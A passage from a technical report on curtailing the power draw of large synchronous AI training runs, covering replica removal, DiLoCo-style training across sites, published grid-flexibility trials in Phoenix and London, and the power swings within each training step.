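Almost all of this evidence comes from failures or from changes in the supply of machines. Few tests have removed chips because of the electricity grid, and those tests were small or differed from a large synchronous run in some important way.

The Phoenix trial reduced jobs' GPU counts to meet a power target on a 256-GPU cluster, but it restarted the jobs to do so. *CarbonScaler* (2023) changes the number of replicas in a training job as the grid's carbon intensity rises and falls, but it does not have to meet a power limit by a deadline. *Flex* (2025) applies the same idea to whole clusters. In tests on recorded workloads, it reduced carbon emissions by up to 49.5 percent when jobs were highly scalable.

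In *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows* (Wiesner, Becker and colleagues, 2026), entire sites joined and left a run according to recorded grid signals, but each site had four GPUs and the sites synchronized only every ten minutes. *PowerScale* (Mehboob, Zink and colleagues, 2026) also uses simulation to study sites with varying power.

None of these tests removed replicas from a large, tightly synchronized run to meet a grid operator's target while the other replicas kept training. Meta's and Google's results make it likely that this would work, but they don't show what would happen if several replicas left together, or whether the site's power would fall by the expected amount. Large replicas would also make it hard to reduce power gradually. Removing three of them one at a time would cut power in steps of 8 MW, while a 25 MW cut spread over 15 minutes requires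 a reduction of about 1.7 MW per minute. With 1,000-GPU replicas, removing one about every 50 seconds would stay close to that rate.

### When replicas straddle power feeds

Removing a replica helps only if its chips draw power from where it is short. Suppose two feeds supply the example site with 50 MW each, and the utility needs the load on feed A cut by 24 MW. If each replica lies entirely on one feed, the operator shuts down three of the five on feed A and keeps 70 percent of the run.

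If every replica is split evenly between the feeds, shutting one down saves only 4 MW on feed A, so the operator has to shut down six. This cuts the site's load by 48 MW, half of it on a feed that had power to spare, and leaves the run with 40 percent of its chips. Using smaller replicas doesn't help if they are split in the same way.

Losing feed A completely would be worse. Five replicas would survive if each replica were on a single feed, but none would if every replica were split across both feeds, even though half the GPUs would still have power. Those GPUs might not hold the whole model, because all ten half-replicas on feed B could contain the same half of the layers. The run would have to go back to a checkpoint.

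Network design often prevents the worst version of this problem. Salpekar and colleagues keep each replica within one building or part of a building, because the delay between GPUs in different buildings is 30 times that within a rack. But a replica can still draw power from several switchboards. At Meta's 36 GPUs and 49.2 kW per rack, a 5,500-GPU replica fills 153 racks and needs about 7.5 MW, so it takes at least three of the site's 3 MW switchboards. If one switchboard is overloaded, removing the whole replica sheds more than twice as much load as necessary.

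An operator who discovers the problem late could cap only the GPUs on feed A, but those GPUs would slow the entire run. With enough notice before the cut, software like LiveR or DynaTrain could form new replicas from chips on the same feed. It is simpler to assign chips to replicas by power feed when the run starts.

### Bringing chips back

Chips that return after an event draw power before they contribute to training. If their servers were off, they first have to go through most of a normal restart. They also hold an old version of the model or none, and the current version keeps changing because the other chips are still training.

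Salpekar and colleagues solve this with the all-reduce, which gives every replica the same combined gradient. While the healthy replicas compute step 100, the returning replica copies the model as it stood after step 99. At the end of the step, it contributes a gradient of zero and applies the same update as the others, which makes its model identical to theirs. The average must again count only the replicas that processed data. If seven replicas did so and one sent zeros, the divisor is seven.

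The copy has to finish within one step, or the other replicas must wait. This is easier in Meta's runs, where steps take 20 seconds, than in the example run, where each returning GPU would have to receive 2.5 GB in two seconds, or 14 GB if each replica had 1,000 GPUs. Meta sends this data through the host computers' ordinary network connections so that it doesn't compete with training traffic.

In Meta's test, bringing a replica back still stalled the run for about 100 seconds. The returning replica's first step was slow because it had to load its first batch of data, among other tasks, and the healthy replicas sometimes waited for a copy that had started late. LiveR reduces the first kind of delay by having new chips compile their code and do a trial run of their communication separately before they join.

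For a three-hour event, these overheads are modest compared with the 49,500 GPU-hours lost while three replicas are absent. Restarting the replicas adds 2,750 GPU-hours if it takes ten minutes, and a 100-second stall of the other seven adds about 1,070. If the replicas return one at a time to limit the ramp and each causes its own stall, the stalls total about 3,700 GPU-hours.

In a ten-minute event, the missing replicas lose only 2,750 GPU-hours of training, less than the restart and a single stall together. The operator could instead pause the replicas with their software running and their connections intact, so that they would need only a fresh copy of the model to rejoin. Pausing a replica saves about 6 MW, compared with 8 MW for shutting it down, so a 24 MW cut requires pausing four replicas instead of shutting down three. If rejoining takes almost no GPU time, pausing four loses less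 training than shutting down three in events shorter than about 40 minutes, and more in longer ones.

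## Training that synchronizes less often

After resizing, a run has fewer chips, but they still exchange gradients at every step. Other methods let groups of chips train separately for many steps and combine their results occasionally. A group can be a whole data center, with one or more replicas that synchronize at every step. While training separately, each group has its own slightly different version of the model.

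Here, each group updates its weights at every local step, unlike in gradient accumulation, which also delays the all-reduce but keeps the weights fixed until the exchange. Because the groups don't need each other at every step, one could in principle lose power without stopping the others.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

Most recent work builds on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). One round works as follows:

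1. All M groups start from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each group takes H inner steps on its own data with a version of Adam, and ends with its own weights, θₘ.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the shared ones, and the groups average these differences:

   Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ)

4. An outer optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. All the groups load the result and start again.

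If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ, the new model would be the average of the groups' models. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates forward in a running total, v. In a common form, with DiLoCo's settings, this is

v ← 0.9v + Δ, then θ ← θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9v)

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and one group moves it to 0.90 while another moves it to 0.94. Plain averaging would give 0.92, a decrease of 0.08. In the first round, the outer optimizer lowers the weight a little further, to about 0.894.

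In the main test, eight groups trained a 150-million-parameter model and exchanged results every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a synchronous run with the same compute and data. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A run that used the same compute for eight times as many ordinary updates reached 14.72, but took eight times as long.

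The 2023 version is now mainly of historical interest. Its largest model had 400 million parameters, and every group had to finish its inner steps before any could begin the next round. Douillard and colleagues simulated lost messages and found that perplexity rose by only 2.1 percent when half of the groups' updates failed to arrive. But the groups whose updates were lost kept training, which a site without power can't do.

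### Streaming and asynchronous versions

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed DiLoCo so that the groups exchange one fragment of the model at a time, keep training while the data travels, and send each number in 4 bits. With a one-billion-parameter model and two groups, the new version matched synchronous training while sending 400 times less data.

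Training during the exchange makes the combined result stale, because it reflects weights from some steps ago. In these tests, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent. But *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that training broke down after roughly 500 to 900 steps in 1.5-billion-parameter models that used a five-step delay and were not divided into fragments.

Streaming DiLoCo still needs every group to take part. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes that requirement. A central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, collects one of 24 fragments at each step, so each fragment is exchanged every 24 steps. The syncer can proceed with as few as one group, but it waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It gives a missing group a weight of zero, and the remaining groups keep training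 without a pause.

The table compares these methods with synchronous training. The scores for Decoupled DiLoCo are averages over text and image benchmarks, where higher is better.

| Method | Model size | Groups | Steps between exchanges | Result, with synchronous baseline | If a group is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 150 million | 8 | 500 | Perplexity 15.02 (15.30) | The others wait |
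| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | Loss 2.45 (2.45) | The others wait |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | Text 69.8 (70.1), images 58.8 (58.7) | The others continue |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | 8 | 24 | Text 68.0 (67.8), images 55.3 (56.2) | The others continue |

Google's researchers also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With eight groups, the system used 88 percent of its capacity for useful steps, compared with 58 percent for a synchronous run that could drop failed chips. The five-billion-parameter model's scores hardly changed. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

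### What infrequent exchange costs

The longer groups train apart, the more their models diverge. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the average of their changes then becomes a poorer substitute for the update synchronous training would have made. In the 2023 experiments by Douillard and colleagues, exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 percent.

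Using more groups can also make the model worse. *Decoupled DiLoCo* reports that the groups' changes are almost at right angles to each other, so averaging M of them gives a change only about 1/√M as long as each one, or a quarter as long with 16 groups. Averaging the lengths and directions separately corrects this shrinkage. With 16 groups, it raised a two-billion-parameter model's average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and its image score from 28.2 to 33.6, but the image score was still below the 37.6 achieved with eight groups. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) attributes such losses partly to the inner optimizers, because each one estimates its running averages from its own group's data alone.

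Too much asynchrony is also harmful. In a test with chips of different speeds, when the syncer didn't wait for other groups, it usually used results from only one group at a time. The image score was then 25.7, compared with 37.6 when it waited for all eight groups. Waiting briefly raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any group idle.

### When one of two sites loses power for three hours

Suppose the example run is split between two sites on different grids. Each site has 27,500 GPUs in five replicas and draws 50 MW. The run uses Decoupled DiLoCo with one group per site, and site A has to shed its entire load for three hours.

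With a little notice, site A can send its latest changes for every fragment before it stops. If it stops without notice, the run loses the work site A has done since each fragment's last exchange. That is 12 steps on average, or about 24 seconds of site A's work (180 GPU-hours). The syncer has to keep running, so no part of it can depend on site A's power supply.

Site B takes 5,400 steps during the event. It trains the complete model and can keep its batch size and learning rate, but the run processes half as much data as usual. The run therefore loses 82,500 GPU-hours, equal to an hour and a half of progress at full size. Each site should have a similar mix of data, because if site A had all the computer code, the model would learn nothing from code for three hours. As with resizing, the remaining site can take over the absent site's unread data, which Wiesner and colleagues arrange at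 the start of each round.

The run is also more vulnerable to failures while site A is off. At the failure rate assumed for the example run, site B would fail about every two hours, and each failure would stop training completely because no other group would be working.

When power returns, site A's copy of the model is 5,400 steps old. If the site simply continued from that copy and sent in its weights, their difference from the current model would mostly reflect the progress it had missed. Averaging them in would pull the shared model backward. Decoupled DiLoCo lets a group resume from an old copy only after a short interruption. After a long one, the group rejoins as follows:

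1. Site A restarts its servers and software, connects to the syncer, and receives a fragment marked with the current step.
2. It asks site B for a copy of the weights and inner optimizer state. Site B keeps training while it sends them.
3. Site A stores the updates that arrive during the transfer, applies them once the copy is complete, and starts training.

The system limits the transfer to 24 steps, or 48 seconds, so that the returning site is no staler than a normal group. Sending the example run's 12 TB of weights and optimizer state in that time takes 2 terabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At 5 gigabits per second, this transfer would take more than five hours, longer than the outage itself. The sites therefore need a much faster link for rejoining, even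 if slow links are enough for smaller models.

If site A takes 20 minutes to restart, that costs another 9,200 GPU-hours, but site B doesn't have to stop.

The closest test of such an outage is a Google experiment with a two-billion-parameter model. Four groups trained throughout, while others joined and left in a simulated day-night cycle. When the number of groups alternated between four and eight, the loss was 0.08 percent higher than with a constant four groups and the same total compute. When the number alternated between four and 16, the loss was 0.23 percent higher.

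In the small multi-site test by Wiesner and colleagues, sites trained when renewable power was in surplus instead of pausing when power was short. Their 561-million-parameter model reached a best perplexity of 14.6, compared with 14.7 at a single site that ran continuously. Each exchange interrupted training for about 115 seconds, so with ten-minute rounds the GPUs did useful work only about 80 percent of the time. Most of that lost time came from slow software for sending the model and restarting processes, which a production system could improve.

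### Does looser synchronization solve the grid problem?

If groups of chips can train well while synchronizing less often, a developer can put them on different grids and pause a group when its grid is short of power. The groups' power draw would also no longer rise and fall together. For this to work, model quality has to hold at frontier scale, groups have to be able to pause independently, and the power swings have to shrink.

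The evidence on quality is encouraging but comes from small models. Google's comparisons with synchronous training reach nine billion parameters, while frontier models can have trillions. Some results improve with scale. A two-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly below the synchronous one after 26 billion tokens, but slightly above it after 1.3 trillion. But *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also cites a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues, whose version of DiLoCo was worse than synchronous training even after further training.

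Even a small risk to quality may put developers off. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) reports that Meta considers only methods that leave the training result unchanged, because other methods would complicate its researchers' tuning and debugging. Decoupled DiLoCo partly addresses this objection by recording which groups took part in each exchange, so engineers can replay a run exactly. They would still have to tune a second optimizer and understand how it affects the model.

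The case for independent pausing is stronger, but a synchronous run can achieve much of the same effect by resizing. In the two-site example, the run could remove site A's five replicas and continue at site B. It would lose the same 82,500 GPU-hours, plus about 1,400 if the change stalled site B for three minutes. Looser synchronization therefore saves few GPU-hours in a three-hour event. It helps more when groups stop often, or when the link between sites is too slow for an exchange at every step.

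Synchronous training can work across distant sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt synchronous run across 23 US sites, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Exchanging gradients would lengthen training by at most 5 percent, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI also mentions a test in which NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. A developer who can afford such links can spread a run over several grids without losing model quality.

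Synchronizing less often reduces power swings only in some arrangements, because the chips inside each group still work in lockstep. If the two sites are on different grids, each site still puts its full swing on its own grid. Groups that share a grid connection can partly cancel each other's swings if their steps fall out of phase. With eight equal groups at random phases, the combined swing would typically be about 1/√8, or 35 percent, of the swing if all eight ran in lockstep. This is a calculated estimate, and the groups could still drift back into phase from time to time.

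Methods that make all the groups wait for an exchange can add a longer dip in power. Mehboob and Zink report that GPUs waiting for distant sites draw roughly 25 to 35 percent of their peak power. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this dip because its groups keep training during exchanges.

### Frontier runs at several sites

Developers already spread frontier runs over several buildings or data centers, but the runs whose methods are public synchronize at every step. Lockwood describes in *Multicluster training* how Google trained an early Gemini model synchronously across multiple sites, with one replica on each group of 4,096 chips. Meta began training across multiple buildings with Llama 4, and Li and colleagues report that only 11.3 percent of the runs' network traffic crosses between buildings. Meta now expects power and grid limits to push it to spread runs across regions that may be more than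 200 kilometers apart.

Microsoft has connected sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, an executive describes them as a network of sites supporting one job. That job may not be a single synchronous run, since Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes modern training as a range of workloads, including pretraining, fine-tuning and producing synthetic data.

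Mehboob and Zink describe Microsoft's approach as splitting the model between sites. If so, neither site would hold a complete copy, and shutting one down during a curtailment would stop training at the other.

Google presents Decoupled DiLoCo as one of several approaches it is exploring, and hasn't said that it uses the method for its largest models. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power for them.

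## What field trials of curtailment have shown

Several AI clusters have reduced their power use on request in published trials. The trials used at most 256 GPUs and ran many separate jobs at once. Their organizers argue that much larger sites can do the same, but no published trial has curtailed a single synchronous run that fills a site.

### Phoenix, May 2025

The first trial took place at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona, on 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. It tested Emerald Conductor, software from the startup Emerald AI that sits between the grid operator and the cluster. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* describes a simulator that uses earlier measurements of the jobs to predict how different controls would affect each job's speed and power. Conductor then applies a combination of controls that should meet the power target without slowing any job more than its owner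 allows.

Conductor could cap the GPUs' power, pause a job after saving a checkpoint, or reallocate GPUs so that a job continued on fewer.

The organizers assigned each job to a flexibility tier. Flex 0 jobs, such as chatbots answering users, were not allowed to slow down. Over three to six hours, Flex 1 jobs could lose up to 10 percent of their average throughput, Flex 2 jobs up to 25 percent, and Flex 3 jobs up to 50 percent.

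On May 1 and May 3, as demand peaked at two local utilities, Conductor cut the cluster's power by 25 percent and held the cut for three hours, with 15-minute ramps. The team also re-enacted a California grid emergency from August 2020, which required a 15 percent cut and then another 10 percent partway through. All 33 experiments in the trial met their power targets, and all 212 jobs stayed within their tiers.

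The tiers allowed large losses of work. The organizers tested four mixes of jobs, and the table shows the most throughput each mix could have lost within the tiers, with each job weighted by its number of GPUs.

| Job mix | Share of GPUs on Flex 2 or Flex 3 jobs | Largest permitted loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 80% training, 20% inference | 81% | 36% |
| 50% training, 50% inference, with strict limits on inference | 56% | 25% |
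| 50% training, 50% inference, with flexible inference | 81% | 35% |
| 90% training, 10% inference | 88% | 38% |

These are upper limits, and the actual losses may have been much smaller. But a cluster could lose a quarter or more of its work and still report no violations.

The best way to combine the controls depended on the goal. "Greedy" policies took power from the most flexible jobs first, while "fair" ones spread the slowdown across all jobs in proportion to what their tiers allowed. Fair capping alone gave the highest average throughput, because the software could adjust caps in small amounts. Greedy pausing affected the fewest jobs. The organizers thought that fair capping combined with pausing best balanced throughput against the number of jobs affected, and they used it for the May 3 event. The cluster met the same target on May 1 with pausing and reallocation but no caps.

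*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) cites a peer-reviewed version of the Phoenix results, published in *Nature Energy* in 2026.

### London, December 2025

The London trial used newer chips and much less predictable requests. Over five days, National Grid and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, sent 22 dispatch requests to a cluster of 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The cluster drew about 130 kW, less than one power panel can carry at Meta's 150 MW site.

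Some events gave the cluster no notice or time to ramp. One recreated the conditions of August 9, 2019, when two British power plants failed within seconds of each other and the grid automatically disconnected about a million customers. The cluster cut its power by 30 percent within 40 seconds. In response to a separate surprise request, it cut power by 40 percent in about a minute. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius compare the 40-second response to that of industrial batteries, but it would be far too slow for Texas's Fast Frequency Response program, which requires a response within a quarter of a second.

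The organizers also requested cuts of 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours. In the longest test, the cluster held a 10 percent cut for just over ten hours, and the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8 percent of their normal performance. Most of the reduction came from lower-priority jobs, partly because some were delayed until the event was over.

Across the 22 events, the cluster met all of the more than 200 power targets and ramp limits. NVIDIA's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* describes these as 200 grid events, which overstates the number of separate tests.

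The jobs mostly fine-tuned existing models of up to 70 billion parameters. Dozens of jobs ran at once on the 96 GPUs, so a typical job used only a few. In most experiments, some jobs started and finished several times an hour, and Conductor wasn't given the schedule in advance. This made the cluster's power use harder to predict, but it also let Conductor easily save power by delaying the next job when one finished, which isn't possible in the middle of a training run that lasts for months.

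### Moving inference and simulating a larger site

Williams and colleagues also report a trial with two Oracle clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago, each with 80 H100 GPUs and a capacity of 60 kW. Both were answering requests to a language model. The team capped the Ashburn GPUs at 375 watts each for three hours, and a load balancer sent some of the requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. Ashburn users waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of a reply.

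Moving requests between sites works because each request is small and independent, and both sites already have a copy of the model. A few percent of a synchronous run's work can't be moved this way. NVIDIA also lists a trial in Portland but gives no results for it.

In *Investigating Power Consumption Flexibility of AI Data Centers for Demand Response Participation*, Acun, Hankendi and colleagues at Boston University (2026) simulated a much larger site, with 1,000 servers running jobs that used four or eight GPUs each. They found that such a site could cut its power by up to 20 percent in an emergency. It could also offer 18 to 55 percent of its average power for regulation, a service in which customers raise and lower their demand to follow a grid signal that changes every two seconds. Sites that ran training jobs could offer more regulation than those that ran inference.

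The 55 percent figure doesn't mean that a site could run at full power and then shed 55 percent of it. If average power is P and the site offers a reserve of R, its target at any moment is

P_target = P + yR

where the grid signal y ranges from −1 to 1. A site that offers 55 percent must be able to rise to 1.55 times its average as well as fall to 0.45 times. If the example site could draw at most 100 MW, its average would have to be about 65 MW. A developer who wants to train at full speed all the time has no room to raise power on request.

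The simulation also allowed long delays. It measured a job's delay as the extra time the job took, including time waiting to start, divided by its minimum run time. The limit for training jobs was 3 or 4, so a job could take four or five times its minimum and still count as acceptable, and up to a tenth of jobs could exceed that limit.

The simulation used power measurements from old P100 GPUs. Under the lowest power cap, training a seven-billion-parameter model used 73 percent less power but ran 75 percent slower. Capping power that low therefore saved no energy per unit of training on these chips, though newer ones may behave differently. The simulated software couldn't interrupt a job once it had started, so it relied mainly on caps to control the power of training jobs. In that respect the simulation is more like a single large run than the field trials are, but its largest jobs used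 only eight GPUs.

### The vendor's role

Emerald AI employees wrote most of the Phoenix paper and the London report, and the company has a lot to gain from favorable results. *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $150 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1.05 billion.

Some of Emerald AI's partners also have a stake. NVIDIA's venture arm has invested in the company, and its chief executive, Varun Sivaram, told the podcast Cleaning Up (2026) that National Grid supports it too. The Boston University simulation isn't fully independent either, because its senior author, Ayse Coskun, is Emerald AI's chief scientist, according to NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*.

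The involvement of the vendor, Emerald AI, is a weak reason to doubt that the power fell. In London, Nebius supplied readings from its own rack meters, and outside organizations chose the size and timing of the cuts. The vendor's involvement matters more for choices that made the test easier or harder, such as which jobs to run and how much each could slow down. In Phoenix, Emerald AI made those choices with Databricks and other industry partners.

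### From a mixed cluster to one large run

In National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, Emerald AI's Sivaram says the same approach can work at much larger AI factories. That is plausible for a large site with thousands of separate jobs. It is much less certain for a site with one training run, because the trials relied on several conditions that such a site may not meet.

Some jobs are less urgent than others. Databricks' chief AI scientist, Jonathan Frankle, told NVIDIA (2025) that often only a small percentage of jobs can't tolerate interruption, while the rest vary in priority. A site with only one training run has no less important job to slow down. When a large run shares a site with other work, it is usually the job the operator wants to protect. Meta's controller, for instance, takes power from large training runs last.

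Even fleets with many jobs may have less low-priority work than the trials did. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) analyzed six months of records from 155,410 GPUs at the Chinese company Alibaba. The records don't include power readings, so Li estimated power from how heavily the GPUs were used. Stopping all low-priority jobs would have saved an average of 3.55 MW, about 12 percent of the power used by all jobs but only 6.35 percent of facility power. Ninety-five percent of the time, the fleet could have sustained a cut of 2.32 MW, about 4 percent of facility power, for four hours.

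Alibaba might be able to cut more than these figures show, because Li didn't consider capping the higher-priority jobs. But the figures suggest that a 25 percent cut at a site like this would require slowing work that its owners consider important.

The trials also relied on jobs that each used no more power than the trial needed to cut. The biggest jobs in Phoenix used 64 GPUs, a quarter of the cluster. Pausing one would have achieved most of a 25 percent cut, and small adjustments to other jobs could have achieved the rest. Pausing the example run would remove roughly 60 MW when the grid operator wants only 25 MW.

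A site running a mix of jobs becomes easier to control as it grows, because each job becomes a smaller share of the total. The grid has long depended on the same effect. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Barrier to Bridge* that millions of small customers produce a smooth total load as long as their demands don't rise and fall together, and that a large training campus breaks this pattern. Adding GPUs to a synchronous run doesn't bring this benefit, because they all work on the same job.

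The Phoenix team treated checkpointing overhead as negligible because training jobs often run for days or weeks and grid events are rare. This may hold for a large run too, even if each restart takes 20 minutes. The team cites research suggesting that cuts for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 gigawatts of new data centers in the United States. If those hours came in three-hour events, restarts would take about 22 hours a year, or 0.25 percent of the run's time. But restarting after each of London's 22 events would take more than seven hours in five days, or 6 percent of the run's time.

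The Phoenix team measured only GPU power, using NVIDIA's monitoring tool. The utility bills for the whole site's power, which falls by a smaller percentage than GPU power does.

The London team came closer to measuring total power. Its software estimated the draw of whole racks from GPU readings, and the team checked the estimates against the rack meters. But rack meters can also be wrong. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently reported more power than they used, so Meta corrects their readings with sensors on the panels upstream.

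Rack readings also exclude the building's cooling. At Meta, short peaks in summer cooling demand sometimes exceeded the planned level. Utilities often need curtailment on hot afternoons, when cooling may offset part of the reduction from the GPUs. An operator who measured only GPU power could think the site had met its target when it hadn't.

### Can one command cap the whole run?

Supporters of flexible AI sites can reasonably reply to much of this that a site with one run doesn't need to choose among jobs, because it can send every GPU the same power cap. The run doesn't have to save or restart, and the reduction can be as small as the grid operator wants. Capping alone also gave the best average throughput in the Phoenix trial. A single run may be easier to control than the changing mix of jobs in the London trial, since the site operator knows what every GPU will be doing for the next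 three hours.

Colangelo and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in their H200 tests, where they capped every GPU in a job equally. Even in the least flexible job, the percentage drop in power averaged 1.10 times the percentage drop in speed.

The largest of these jobs used 32 GPUs. The team set each cap before the job started, so they didn't test changing a cap during training. They based their results on the highest tenth of the readings to leave out pauses for checkpoints and evaluations. This could hide occasional slow steps, which matter more in a run with thousands of servers.

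Sending a command to every server is also harder when there are thousands. If a few servers miss the command to reduce power, the run is barely affected because their GPUs finish early and wait for the others, but a single server that misses the command to return to full power slows the entire run until someone finds it. The operator would therefore need to check every server's power limit after each event.

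A uniform cap would probably still reduce power, because each GPU has its own limit, whether it works with 31 others or 55,000. That argument gives much less support to the claim that important work hardly slows down. In London, the top-priority jobs lost 1.2 percent of their performance during the ten-hour, 10 percent cut because other jobs took more of the reduction. The same cut at the meter would require about 14 percent less GPU power in the example run. At the typical ratios that Colangelo and colleagues measured for dense models and mixture-of-experts pretraining, this would slow the whole run by 10 or 11 percent and lose about an hour of progress.

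Pretraining may also be harder to curtail than the trials' mix of jobs suggests. In Phoenix, pretraining jobs slowed more under moderate caps than fine-tuning and inference jobs did. The number of GPUs made little difference to the slowdown, which is encouraging for larger runs, but the largest job was almost a thousand times smaller than the example run.

### What a decisive trial would look like

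A convincing test would use a single synchronous pretraining run that takes up most of a site of at least 50 MW. The utility would ask for a 25 percent cut in power, measured at its own meter, and would choose the time without warning the developer. The run would have to hold the cut for three hours and follow the required ramps down and back up. At least one event should fall on a hot day.

The developer would report how many tokens the run processed during the event and in similar periods before and after it. Besides average speed, the results should include the slowest steps, any failures, and the time it took to get every GPU back to full speed. Someone without a financial interest in the software should publish the results with the meter data.

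The H200 results imply that a cut of this size would slow the example run by 25 to 28 percent. Capping would be an attractive way to curtail large runs if the real slowdown were closer to 15 percent, but switching off some replicas would probably be better if it were 35 percent. A good trial would therefore test both methods on the same run. It would also repeat each one several times, because a single success is little evidence of how often the run would crash.

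A site large enough for this could exist soon. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), NVIDIA, Digital Realty and Emerald AI planned to open a 96 MW power-flexible site in Virginia later in 2026. If the site runs many separate jobs, a trial there would mainly show that the London method works at a larger scale.

OpenAI has committed to much larger cuts at its planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia. Georgia Power expects the campus to need about 3,200 MW, and OpenAI has agreed to reduce that by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that the company wants similar arrangements at other campuses it develops, with the size, speed and length of the cuts varying by site. A 1,000 MW cut would be thousands of times larger than any in the published trials. But if several jobs shared the campus, OpenAI could make the cut by stopping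 less important ones, without pausing or slowing its largest training run.

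## Why power demand swings within each training step

A synchronous run's power draw rises and falls with every step, even when nobody asks for a curtailment. These swings grow with the number of chips.

### How lockstep adds up the dips

Choukse and colleagues point out that a GPU's power draw falls from near its TDP to near idle because it stops computing, not because it starts communicating. A GPU that exchanges data while still computing therefore keeps drawing nearly full power.

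If N chips work independently, most of their dips in power cancel out, and the fluctuation in their total draw grows only with √N. When the chips work in lockstep, their dips coincide and the fluctuation grows with N. If each of the example run's 55,000 GPUs worked on its own job, their total draw would fluctuate about 235 times less.

Power should also rise faster than it falls. The GPUs finish computing at slightly different times, but none can start the next step until the exchange is over, so they all start almost together.

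Data-center GPUs can also exceed their TDP for around 50 milliseconds, as long as they average no more than the TDP over a second, according to Choukse and colleagues. The power supplies in the rack normally absorb these peaks. In *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) reports a claim by Drew Baglino, whose company is developing equipment to manage power fluctuations, that a 1-gigawatt site may draw 1.5 gigawatts for a split second. That could happen only if the peaks got past the power supplies.

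### The size and frequency of the swing

Suppose the example run's GPUs draw 55 MW while computing and spend the last 0.4 seconds of each two-second step exchanging gradients. If each GPU's power draw falls to 209 watts during the exchange, the estimate for a GPU paused in place, their total drops to 11.5 MW. The site then alternates between 100 MW and 56 MW, a swing of about 44 MW, and averages 91 MW. For the site to average 100 MW, the GPUs would have to draw more while computing, and the swing would be about 54 MW.

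The dip may be much shallower in practice. If the GPUs still drew 400 watts each during the exchange, the swing would be 33 MW. If their power fell by only 30 percent, the swing would be about 17 MW.

One dip every two seconds is a frequency of 0.5 hertz (Hz), or half a cycle per second. Because the power drops and recovers abruptly, the swing also contains harmonics, which are oscillations at multiples of that frequency. If the dip is rectangular and takes up a fraction d of the step, the nth component has a peak-to-peak size of

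Pₙ = (4A / nπ) × |sin(nπd)|

where A is the full swing. The table applies this to the 44 MW swing, first with the 0.4-second dip and then with a dip half as long.

| Component | 2-second step with a 0.4-second dip | 1.8-second step with a 0.2-second dip |
|---|---|---|
| First | 33 MW at 0.5 Hz | 19 MW at 0.56 Hz |
| Second | 26 MW at 1 Hz | 18 MW at 1.1 Hz |
| Third | 18 MW at 1.5 Hz | 16 MW at 1.7 Hz |
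| Fourth | 8 MW at 2 Hz | 14 MW at 2.2 Hz |

In the right-hand column, engineers overlap more of the communication with computing, so the GPUs spend less time waiting and both the dip and the step are shorter. The slowest component shrinks by more than 40 percent. But the fourth component grows, because the dip is just as deep as before and a shorter dip contains relatively more of the higher frequencies. Removing the dip completely would require overlapping the whole exchange with computing. That is difficult because the backward pass works from the model's last layer to its first, so when the first layer's gradients are ready to send, the GPUs have nothing left to compute until the exchange is over.

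A longer step lowers all the frequencies. With 20-second steps like those in Meta's largest runs, the components would be 0.05 Hz apart. If the dip took up the same fraction of the step, the 8 MW component would move from 2 Hz to 0.2 Hz.

### Dips from saving checkpoints

Checkpoints cause less frequent but longer dips in power. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes power dropping steeply during a save and rising sharply tens of seconds later. In the example run, a ten-second blocking save after every 268 seconds of training would cause a dip about every four and a half minutes. Power might fall no further than in an ordinary step, but it would stay down 25 times as long.

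One cycle every four and a half minutes is less than 0.004 Hz, far too slow to build up an oscillation between power plants, but the grid still has to absorb a large drop and rise in demand each time. A background save that stalls training for 0.2 seconds would barely stand out from the normal dips.

### Resonance

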